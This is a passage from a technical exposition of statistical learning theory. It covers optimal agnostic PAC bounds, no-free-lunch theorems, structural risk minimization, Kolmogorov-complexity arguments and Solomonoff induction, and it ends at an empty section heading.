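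*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) showed that ERM is not quite optimal when we take L* into account. For some classes, the main term in the excess risk of any proper learner is too large by a factor of √(ln(1/L*)). This factor is modest, about 2.1 when L* = 0.01. In the paper's construction, the right answer is +1 everywhere, but each hypothesis answers −1 at exactly d points. A proper learner therefore has to find the d points where answering −1 adds the least error, while an improper learner can answer +1 everywhere.

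They also designed an improper learner that avoids the penalty. It looks for pairs of nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. When two hypotheses disagree on an input, exactly one is wrong, so both have a lower error rate on the inputs where they agree. The algorithm uses one predictor for the inputs where the pairs agree and another for the rest. Its guarantee was optimal except when L* is very small, where the dominant term had an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, that factor is about 15,700.

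In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed it. They constructed an improper learner that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + C [ √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ],

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the distribution. A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, applies to every learner, including improper and randomized ones. The theorem therefore settles how the optimal excess risk depends on L*, d, δ and n, up to constant factors.

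The number of examples needed to bring each term down to ε shows how the bound changes from the realizable rate to the agnostic one. Ignoring C, the square-root term requires L*(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples and the other term requires (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The larger of these gives the order of magnitude of the sample size. The table uses d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, so d + ln(1/δ) is about 13.

| L* | Examples for the square-root term | Examples for the other term |
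|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 65,000 | 1,300 |

The two numbers are equal when L* = ε. If L* is below ε, the problem needs about as many examples as a realizable one, even though no hypothesis is perfect. Above ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to L*. For any fixed L* above zero, the 1/ε² term eventually becomes the larger one as ε shrinks.

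These sample sizes show only the shape of the bound, because the proven value of C is 7 × 10⁸. With the same d and δ, and with L* = 0, the guarantee is uninformative until n reaches about 9 billion, because before then it is above 1, the maximum possible risk. For L* = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee would require more than 6 × 10²¹ examples, compared with 13,000 in the table. The large constant comes from the inequalities in the proof, so the algorithm may need far less data than this. But we can't use the theorem to decide how many examples to collect, or to predict whether this learner would beat ERM on a real dataset.

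The constants come from the proof, in which Mathiasen and colleagues start with a learner that sees n inputs and all but one of their labels, and has to predict the missing label. Each way of labeling the n inputs is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. The visible labels leave two possible corners, joined by an edge, so a prediction rule chooses one end of every edge. They prove that some rule makes at most m + 120√(dm) + 7,202d mistakes on every true labeling when each label is hidden in turn, where m is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes on the n inputs under that labeling.

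The learner then averages the predictions of rules trained on samples of increasing size, which raises the constant to 17,000. Finally, it uses fresh data to choose a cutoff that turns the average into a yes-or-no prediction. A majority vote would be simpler, but it can double the risk. Doubling is harmless when L* is zero, but if L* is 0.14, it would give a guarantee near 0.28, which is too weak for agnostic learning. The cutoff avoids this but makes the constant much larger. Following this construction literally is also infeasible for any realistic sample, because the cube has 2ⁿ corners.

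### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

A learner that works only when some hypothesis is perfect might seem useless when none is. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, show how to use it as a component of an agnostic learner. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs without labels and a separate sample of labeled examples.
2. List every way that some hypothesis in H could label the unlabeled inputs. Run the realizable learner once on each of these labelings and collect its outputs.
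3. Return the output that makes the fewest mistakes on the labeled sample.

Step 2 runs the realizable learner only on labelings that some hypothesis fits perfectly, not on real labels, so the learner's guarantee applies. One of these labelings comes from h*, the best hypothesis in the class. We do not know which one, but the method tries them all. On the labeling from h*, the learner returns, with high probability, a predictor h′ that disagrees with h* on at most ε/2 of inputs. Since h′ can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, its risk is at most L* + ε/2.

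Step 3 runs ERM on a finite list. With enough labeled examples, every predictor on the list has training error within ε/4 of its risk, so the training error of h′ is at most L* + 3ε/4. The predictor ERM returns has training error no higher than that of h′, so its risk is at most L* + ε.

For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, we divide the failure probability equally between steps 2 and 3. The realizable learner can put its threshold at the smallest input labeled 1. It needs 738 inputs to get within 0.005 of the right threshold with probability 0.975. Thresholds can label 738 different inputs in 739 ways, so step 2 produces at most 739 candidates. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 880,000 labeled examples for step 3. A direct analysis of ERM would require fewer, but this calculation shows that finding a good candidate takes no more data than in the realizable case, and that the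 1/ε² factor comes entirely from choosing between imperfect candidates.

For yes-or-no labels, any class learnable in the realizable case is therefore also learnable in the agnostic case. Learning theorists had known this since the early 1990s, but they originally proved it indirectly, by showing that each kind of learnability is equivalent to uniform convergence, which means that a large sample brings the training errors of all hypotheses close to their risks at the same time. The argument by Hopkins and colleagues does not need uniform convergence, so it also covers learners that work only for certain input distributions.

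An example from Benedek and Itai shows that the reduction can work where ERM fails. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and H contains "always 1" together with every function that is 1 on a finite set of inputs and 0 elsewhere. In the realizable case, a single example is enough. If its label is 1, the learner outputs "always 1", and if its label is 0, it outputs "always 0", because a finite set of inputs has probability zero. ERM can fail on this class however large the sample is. When "always 1" is true, a hypothesis that is 1 only on the training inputs also fits the sample perfectly, but its risk is 1. The reduction still works because the one-example learner produces only "always 1" and "always 0" as candidates, and step 3 chooses between them.

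The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many possible labels, because each label can contain a complete description of the function that produced it. One noiseless example then identifies the function, but even slight noise can destroy the description. The reduction can also take far too long to run, and for some classes no efficient reduction exists unless P = NP.

### Rates for one fixed distribution

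All the bounds so far are worst-case bounds, in which the hardest distribution can change with the sample size. In the coin example, the hardest coin has a smaller bias when the learner has more data. A real problem has one distribution, which does not change as data accumulate. The theory of universal rates therefore fixes the distribution and describes how fast the expected excess risk falls as n grows, with constants that may depend on the distribution.

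A finite class has a definite gap between L* and the next lowest risk. Once the sample is large enough to resolve that gap, the probability that ERM picks a worse hypothesis falls exponentially with sample size. With 1,000 hypotheses and a gap of 0.01, the bound on that probability is 2,000e^(−0.00005n), which is 5% at 212,000 examples and about one in 800,000 at twice that number. In the realizable case, the probability also falls exponentially, but the exponent is proportional to the gap instead of its square, so it falls much faster when the gap is small.

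In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran determined the optimal rates for all classes with yes-or-no labels. The table compares these rates with the realizable and worst-case rates for several examples.

| Class | Worst-case agnostic rate | Fixed distribution, realizable | Fixed distribution, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, with three or more hypotheses | 1/√n | Exponential | Exponential |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1/√n | Exponential | Almost exponential |
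| Thresholds on the real line | 1/√n | 1/n | Slightly faster than 1/√n |
| Non-decreasing functions of two whole numbers | Not learnable | Exponential | Almost exponential |
| All functions on an infinite set | Not learnable | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The two threshold classes have the same VC dimension but differ in how long we can keep asking questions. Suppose we ask for the label of one input after another, and an opponent may give any answer as long as some threshold agrees with all the answers so far. On the real line, we can always ask about a point inside the interval where the threshold could still be, and the opponent can answer either way. On the whole numbers, once the opponent has given the label 1 to some number, only finitely many thresholds remain, so we eventually have no such question left to ask. Hanneke and Moran proved that an infinite class has an almost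 exponential rate exactly when no strategy guarantees that we can keep asking such questions forever, whatever the opponent answers.

For thresholds on the real line, the realizable case still has a clear advantage even when the distribution is fixed. "Slightly faster than 1/√n" means that, for each distribution, the excess risk multiplied by √n goes to zero as n grows. No single rate faster than 1/√n holds for every distribution.

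The rates also depend on the algorithm. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that ERM guarantees only the slightly-faster-than-1/√n rate for every infinite class of finite VC dimension. One such class is thresholds on the whole numbers, where the best learner achieves an almost exponential rate. Since ERM is optimal in the worst-case agnostic analysis, these results show that worst-case optimality is an incomplete guide to performance on a single problem. But we cannot use a universal rate to decide how much data to collect, because its constants depend on the distribution we are trying to learn.

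These slow rates come from distributions without approximation error. Hanneke and Moran describe cases where L* is above the Bayes risk as "rather easy". Some improper learners approach the Bayes risk on every distribution as n grows, so if the Bayes risk is below L*, they eventually do better than every hypothesis in the class. In the original threshold example, such a learner's risk would fall below the best threshold's 0.14 and approach 0.05. How much data this takes depends on the distribution, and the risk can converge to the Bayes risk arbitrarily slowly.

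## Why not include every possible hypothesis?

Approximation error comes from leaving good predictors out of the hypothesis class H. Including every function from inputs to labels would avoid this and make every problem without noise realizable. But for any prediction on an unseen input, H would then contain a function that fits the training data and makes that prediction, so the data alone could not show which prediction is right. No-free-lunch theorems formalize this problem.

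### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that uses only counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A function that fits these data can assign any of the k labels to each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. If we fix the label of one unseen input, the other unseen inputs remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that label. This number is the same for every label, so the fitting functions are split evenly among the k labels at every unseen input.

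In one example, the inputs and labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0), with about 15 quintillion functions for each value.

Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives f₁(0) = 0. Another function that fits is

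f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at the three observed inputs and, because 19 is prime, at no others. The two functions therefore disagree on all 16 unseen inputs, and f₂(0) = 9.

A small class of functions is less likely to fit the data by luck, but this doesn't favor f₁ over f₂, because each belongs to a class of 361 functions. f₁ is one of the linear functions a₁x + a₀. f₂ is one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but it is also one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In both classes of 361, two observations determine the function, and a random third label would match it one time in 19.

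Ebtekar and colleagues built the second class by looking at the data, so the usual statistical guarantees do not cover it. But a learner who fixed that class in advance would have exactly the same guarantee as one who fixed the linear class. A general preference for low-degree polynomials doesn't settle which class to choose either. The function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but no polynomial of degree five or less matches more than 10 of its 19 values.

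Standard statistical methods do not, on their own, favor one function that fits the data over another. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on all functions still gives each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19 after the three observations. Another statistician could randomly draw functions that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out data, but that function would still be random on every other input.

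### A theorem about every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a stronger result for yes-or-no labels. Take any learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. There is then a distribution D for which some function has zero risk, but the learner's output has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose any 2m inputs and let D draw uniformly from them. Toss a fair coin to label each input, and keep the labels fixed afterwards. The resulting labeling is a function with zero risk.
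2. The learner sees m examples, which cover at most half of the 2m inputs. The data carry no information about the coin tosses for the remaining inputs, so the learner's prediction at each of them is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over tosses and samples, its risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
3. The average over all labelings cannot exceed the largest value, so for at least one labeling the learner's expected risk is 1/4 or more. Use that labeling.
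4. Let p be the probability that the learner's risk is at least 1/8. Its expected risk is then at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since this must be at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7.

The proof uses coin tosses only to find the bad labeling, and the final distribution has no noise. Hirata (2025) formalized the result in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof. If the domain is k times as large as the sample, instead of twice as large, the same reasoning gives an expected risk of at least (1 − 1/k)/2, which is 0.495 for k = 100.

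The bad distribution depends on the learner. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs the right labeling for that distribution would have zero risk on it. The theorem therefore shows that every learner fails on some problem that another learner would solve.

If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the theorem applies to every sample size. No amount of data is enough to guarantee a risk below 1/8 with a probability above 6/7, so the class of all functions is not PAC learnable. Including every function makes every noiseless problem realizable, but doesn't provide a learning guarantee for any of them. A particular learner may still do well on a particular problem, but assuming realizability doesn't explain why, because the assumption no longer rules anything out.

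If the domain is finite, a learner can eventually memorize every label, but this is rarely practical. Thirty yes-or-no features produce about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any sample smaller than half that number.

The proof uses a distribution that spreads its probability evenly, but real data often repeat common inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, extended the theorem to uneven distributions and found that the number of examples needed is on the order of the exponential of the distribution's Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. For a uniform distribution over N inputs, that exponential is N. If nearly all the probability falls on a hundred inputs, a learner can memorize those and ignore the rest. But photographs and long passages of text almost never repeat exactly, so their entropy is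 high and memorization is unrealistic.

### Averaging over all problems

The best-known version of no free lunch, which David Wolpert published in 1996, averages a method's error over many problems instead of constructing one on which the method does badly. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If we weight the histories equally, all 128 possible methods have an average error of 1/2, so a method that expects the past to continue does no better than one that expects the opposite.

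Wolpert proved the corresponding result for classification. Every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside the training set when we average uniformly over all possible relationships between inputs and labels. He concluded that cross-validation, which chooses the model that did best on held-out data, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that did worst.

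This theorem depends on how we weight the problems, unlike Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's, which is only that a bad problem exists. Wolpert's theorem also ignores errors on training inputs, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include in the risk. Wolpert justifies this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) by arguing that a learner's ability to reproduce its training set is usually not of interest and can make results misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that when labels are noisy, a learner still has something to estimate on inputs it has already seen.

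The uniform average is the more serious problem. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that it amounts to assuming a random universe, in which every unseen label is a fair coin toss. Learning is impossible there, so all algorithms do equally well. Wolpert answered that for every non-uniform weighting that favors algorithm A over B, another favors B over A, and that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this repeats the uniform average, this time over weightings instead of problems. They think Wolpert is the one who must justify a uniform distribution over problems, or any distribution at all.

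Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on an average. For every rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This doesn't make all rules equivalent. They cite Gordon Belot's work on predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones, where for every computable rule there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some others, so some rules are strictly better than others but none is best.

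### The bias-complexity trade-off

Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, something that makes it favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The simplest is a restricted hypothesis class. For the 19-number example, the table shows how many observations at different inputs are enough to single out one member of each class, and the lowest risk each class allows when all 19 inputs are equally likely.

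| Class | Functions | Observations needed | Lowest risk if f₁ is true | Lowest risk if f₂ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 2 | 0 | 16/19 |
| x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 2 | 16/19 | 0 |
| All polynomials of degree three or less | 130,321 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All functions | About 2 × 10²⁴ | 19 | 0 | 0 |

If both f₁ and f₂ are plausible, the third class is a good choice because it contains both and needs only two more observations than either small class. After three observations, 19 of its functions still fit, one for each value of f(0), and a fourth observation identifies the right one. The class of all functions has no approximation error either, but the learner must see every input to be sure of every label.

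Enlarging a hypothesis class can lower the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Learning theorists call this the bias-complexity trade-off. In the first section's worked example, switching from thresholds to intervals removed the approximation error, but the class of all functions included a memorizing rule with a large estimation error.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that VC bounds limit the estimation error whatever the distribution, but we need to know something about the domain to keep the approximation error low. When the class is small, training error is at least a good guide to risk, so it tends to be high if the class contains no good hypothesis. For example, if f₂ is true and we fit a linear function to ten different inputs, at least seven of the predictions will be wrong. A learner that can choose any function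 will always fit noiseless data perfectly, so its training error is zero even when its risk is high.

### From exclusion to graded preference

A learner can disfavor a hypothesis without excluding it. Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, replaces the single hypothesis class with a sequence of classes, such as polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. Each class has a finite VC dimension and a weight, and the weights sum to at most one. SRM chooses the hypothesis that minimizes training error plus a penalty. The penalty is larger for classes with a higher VC dimension or a lower weight, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

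The derivation is simplest when each class contains a single hypothesis h with weight w(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of h on m examples differs from its risk by more than

√((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

with probability at most w(h)δ. Because the weights add up to at most one, the probability that this bound fails for any hypothesis is at most δ. SRM uses the bound as the penalty.

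One way to set the weights is to write each hypothesis in a fixed binary code, in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a hypothesis with a b-bit description weight 2^(−b). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.023 for a 10-bit hypothesis, 0.187 for a 1,000-bit one and 0.59 for a 10,000-bit one. SRM therefore chooses the 1,000-bit hypothesis over the 10-bit one only if its training error is more than 0.16 lower.

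With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of SRM's choice is at most the risk of any other hypothesis in the sequence plus twice that hypothesis's penalty. Sterkenburg notes that we cannot calculate this guarantee for the best hypothesis in advance, because we don't know which hypothesis is best or how large its penalty is.

SRM still needs a bias, because the theorem holds for any weights that add up to at most one, and someone has to choose them. Because of that limit, no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or above. In the 19-number example, the two classes have 361 functions each, and each class contains a function that fits all three observations. SRM chooses f₁ if the linear class has the higher weight and f₂ if the other class does.

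For an infinite domain, no sequence of classes with finite VC dimension can together contain every function, so SRM also leaves some functions out. We can avoid this by requiring only that the risk eventually approach the Bayes risk, with no limit on how long it takes. But Sterkenburg points out that this requirement is so weak that a learner can meet it without generalizing. If the inputs are whole numbers, even the memorizing rule meets it, because the rule becomes less and less likely to encounter an input it hasn't seen.

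Sterkenburg defends the preference for simple classes in structural risk minimization without claiming that the truth is simple. He argues that we accept this preference because we want training error to be a reliable guide to risk, and that a learner searching a very rich class must give up some fit for simplicity to guarantee this.

### Can experience supply the bias?

People usually justify an inductive bias by its record on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to this justification, a result they call meta-no-free-lunch. Suppose a learner works through a series of problems and learns the complete true function after each one. Give every possible function a code number. The series is then a function from position to code number. By the earlier result, the series that match all the problems so far divide evenly among every possible function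 for the next one. In the 19-number setting, a thousand past problems with the answer f(x) = x would still leave about 2 × 10²⁴ possible answers to the next problem, each compatible with equally many continuations.

Evolution also depends on a suitable prior, even though it appears to have produced good learners from almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy model in which each creature computes a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day, the environment presents one input, and only creatures that return the same number survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right on those three. But if the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will be right about a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection works like Bayesian updating, with the original population as the prior.

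Real populations would not start out uniform. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that simple molecular machines compute some functions, such as f(x) = x, far more often than others, so selection starts with a useful bias. Experience can improve on that bias, and people are right to learn from which methods have worked before. But inferring future success from past success requires a bias that past results cannot supply.

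### The compressibility objection

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that these theorems have little bearing on practice, because real problems share a structure that the uniform average ignores. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have high complexity because there are too few short programs to output them all. Among strings of a given length, at most one in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself, so at most about one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter.

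Almost all labelings in a uniform average are therefore incompressible, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier with a short description can fit such labels well. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 random labels from ten classes. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has an average log loss of 2.30. If we ignore small terms, their theorem implies that, with high probability, no classifier with a 10,000-bit program has a loss below 2.16 on these labels.

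To test whether real labels are different, they used trained networks to compress them. If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, an encoder can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The total also includes the bits needed to store the network and the decompression program. Even so, for most of the tabular datasets they tried, this took far fewer bits than storing the labels directly. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results rule out, with very high confidence, that the labels were drawn from a uniform distribution over labelings.

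Another experiment tested convolutional networks on tabular data, which they were not designed for. The researchers turned data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links into images with one pixel for each feature. Neighboring pixels in these images have no special relationship, but the networks still predicted well. A bound much like the SRM guarantee, with weights based on compressed size, accounted for most of their performance.

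They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, which combined the number 2 and the position in the sequence using addition, multiplication and integer division. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. Because GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, Goldblum and colleagues also generated binary sequences using GPT-2 networks with random weights. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones even before training, and training strengthened this preference.

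These results support their main practical claim, that one general-purpose learner can handle many different problems. In another experiment, they combined a small image network, which did better on the CIFAR datasets, with a large one, which did better on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They penalized reliance on the large network. The combination did well on both kinds of data, so nobody had to choose a model based on dataset size.

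The experiments are good evidence that the uniform average does not describe real problems, but Wolpert did not say it did. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that he explicitly denied claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. He claimed only that nobody can prove otherwise without assumptions about the target. The evidence for compressibility also comes from past datasets, so by the meta-no-free-lunch argument it cannot prove that the next dataset will be compressible.

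Complexity also depends on the programming language. A language with f₂ built in would make f₂ simpler than f₁. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity under some code, because we can always give the shortest descriptions to the most probable items. They propose favoring programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, which uses a prior over all computer programs.

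### Soft preferences in neural networks

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that learners can, instead of restricting the hypothesis space, use an arbitrarily flexible one with soft inductive biases, which favor some solutions without ruling any out. The paper uses this idea to explain benign interpolation.

Soft biases are an improvement when we are unsure what to exclude. If the truth is in the space but the learner disfavors it, the learner needs more data instead of having a permanent approximation error. The amount of data can still be large. With δ = 0.05, reducing the SRM penalty for a 10,000-bit hypothesis to 0.05 takes about 1.4 million examples.

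A soft preference is still a bias, and it has to suit the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a soft preference over a universal class prevents underfitting, because the class always contains a good fit, but protects against overfitting only if the preference happens to match the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to simplicity as an explanation of benign interpolation therefore applies to soft biases too. Even the SRM theorem doesn't require the weights to favor simple hypotheses. Its proof only requires the learner to fix the weights before seeing the data, so it would work just as well with weights that favored f₂.

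### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how learning theory can recommend some algorithms over others despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems apply to rules whose only input is data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) also takes a hypothesis class as input, so the theorems apply to it only after someone has chosen the class. We can't justify any class for all situations, but we can show that ERM does well relative to any suitable class we give it. A procedure that maximized training error would have no such guarantee, which is a reason to prefer ERM even though both need someone to choose the class.

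The same reasoning separates cross-validation from anti-cross-validation. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million models with a validation set of 20,000 examples. They put the gap between validation and test error below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability, though their formula gives about 2.4. The same kind of bound, applied to every model at once, implies that cross-validation picks a model whose risk is within about five points of the best on the list, while anti-cross-validation picks one within about five points of the worst. Both results hold whether or not the list contains a good model.

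## Could a prior over all computer programs contain the truth?

A Bayesian learner can give positive prior probability to infinitely many hypotheses, but only to countably many, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than one. The set of all functions on an infinite domain is too large for this. Computer programs are countable, because each is a finite string of bits, so a prior can cover all of them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with such a prior, a method now called Solomonoff induction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that this method completes the Bayesian framework by taking every computable probability distribution as a hypothesis.

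A prior over all computer programs contains the truth whenever the truth is computable. But no computer can calculate the resulting predictions, or those of any other method that succeeds on every computable sequence.

### A guarantee for every sequence

Suppose a predictor ν sees a sequence of bits one at a time and gives probabilities for each bit before seeing it. Its log loss on a bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit's actual value. The loss is one bit when p is one half and zero when p is 1. The product of these probabilities over a sequence x is ν(x), the probability ν gave to the whole sequence, so its total loss is log₂(1/ν(x)).

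Now take a countable list of predictors ν₁, ν₂ and so on, with positive weights w(i) that add up to at most one. Their Bayesian mixture is

ξ(x) = w(1)ν₁(x) + w(2)ν₂(x) + …

The mixture's prediction for the next bit is a weighted average of the individual predictions. After each bit, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights, which is ordinary Bayesian updating.

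No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)ν_i(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of ν_i + log₂(1/w(i)).

The regret, which is the mixture's total loss minus that of ν_i, is therefore at most −log₂ w(i). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this constant limits the regret on every sequence. The proof does not depend on where the sequence comes from, so the bound holds even if every predictor in the mixture is wrong.

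We can apply the bound to programs by reusing the code-length weights from structural risk minimization, 2^(−b) for a b-bit program. The mixture's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits more than that of any predictor with a 1,000-bit program. This is at most 0.001 extra bits per symbol over a million symbols, but over the first 1,000 symbols the bound allows one extra bit per symbol, which is as much as a predictor loses by always giving each outcome a probability of one half.

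The guarantee limits the mixture's loss only relative to that of the best predictor in it. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to three predictors, which always assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the next bit being 1, and the sequence is 1010…. After 1,000 bits, the best of the three has a loss of 1,000 bits and the mixture has a loss of about 1,001.6. The regret is at most log₂ 3, but the mixture still predicts no better than a coin flip. A predictor that assigned probability 1 to the alternating sequence would have had no loss.

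### Convergence needs more than low regret

If the mixture contains the true distribution μ, with weight w(μ), the same bound gives a stronger result. The mixture's expected regret against μ is the sum, over all steps, of the expected KL divergence between the true probabilities for the next bit and the mixture's. (The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.) KL divergence is never negative, and the sum can't exceed log₂(1/w(μ)), so the terms must shrink to zero. If w(μ) is 2^(−1,000), the expected divergence can exceed 0.01 bit on at most 100,000 steps.

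In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved a general theorem that gives convergence with probability one if every event with positive probability under the true distribution also has positive probability under the mixture. This condition holds whenever the mixture gives the truth positive weight. Statisticians call the result Bayesian consistency.

In the alternating example, the truth is outside the mixture. The regret bound still holds, but the mixture's predictions stay close to one half forever, so they never converge on the right bits. Sterkenburg also warns that the bound does not guarantee that the mixture will converge whenever one of its members does. If a member's total loss is finite, the mixture's is finite too, so its predictions do converge. But a member can converge so slowly that its total loss is infinite, and then the bound does not ensure that the mixture converges.

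Both results apply to a mixture over all computable measures. A measure gives a probability to every finite sequence, and it is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities. The class includes a measure for every sequence a program can print, such as the binary digits of π, because a measure can put all its probability on one sequence. If the true measure is computable, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Whatever the truth is, the mixture's regret against any computable predictor is at most a constant.

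### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. He argued that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

Suppose a computable predictor p did. We can use it to build a sequence:

1. Run p on the sequence so far, starting with the empty sequence, to get its probabilities for the next bit.
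2. Make the next bit 1 if p gives 1 a probability of at most one half. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Add that bit to the sequence and return to step 1.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But p gives each correct bit a probability of at most one half, so its predictions never converge on the correct bits. p's loss is at least one bit per symbol, while a predictor that follows the same three steps has no loss, so p's regret grows without limit. If p calculates probabilities only approximately, the argument still works, but the bound is slightly more than one half.

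The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. After k ones in n bits, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. The defeating sequence always takes the less probable bit, or 1 if the two are equally probable. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. Continuing in this way gives 101010….

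A better predictor could detect alternation, but the construction would then produce another sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that predicting the opposite takes about as much computing time as running the predictor it beats. Adding this opposite predictor to the mixture therefore helps only until we apply the construction to the enlarged mixture.

The mixture over all computable measures succeeds on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. The obstacle is listing the hypotheses, because a program that listed all the computable measures and nothing else would have to leave out every program that runs forever on some input. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no general test can identify those programs.

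### Letting in the programs that get stuck

Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin supplied the mathematics in the early 1970s. The Solomonoff-Levin approach includes every program, even those that get stuck, so the list of programs is easy to produce.

The approach uses a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine reads input bits and prints output bits that it cannot erase. We feed it fair coin flips and define M(x) as the probability that its output begins with x. Each input that makes the machine print x contributes 2^(−b) to M(x), where b is the number of bits the machine has read when it finishes printing x, so a 20-bit input adds about one in a million.

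Because some programs get stuck, M is only a semi-measure, meaning the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far. For example, suppose a machine reads one coin flip. On heads it prints 1s forever, and on tails it prints a single 1 and then nothing. The probability that its output begins with 1 is 1, but the probability that it begins with 11 is one half and the probability that it begins with 10 is zero, so the two continuations add up to only one half.

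M is also only semi-computable. We can run all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−b) whenever a new input of length b has printed x. The running total never falls and approaches M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is.

These two concessions avoid Putnam's contradiction. M is a mixture of all semi-computable semi-measures and is itself one of them, so the class contains a member with bounded regret against every other member. Putnam's construction requires confirming that some probability is at most one half, which we can never do by computing a running total that could still rise.

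### Why the predictions remain out of reach

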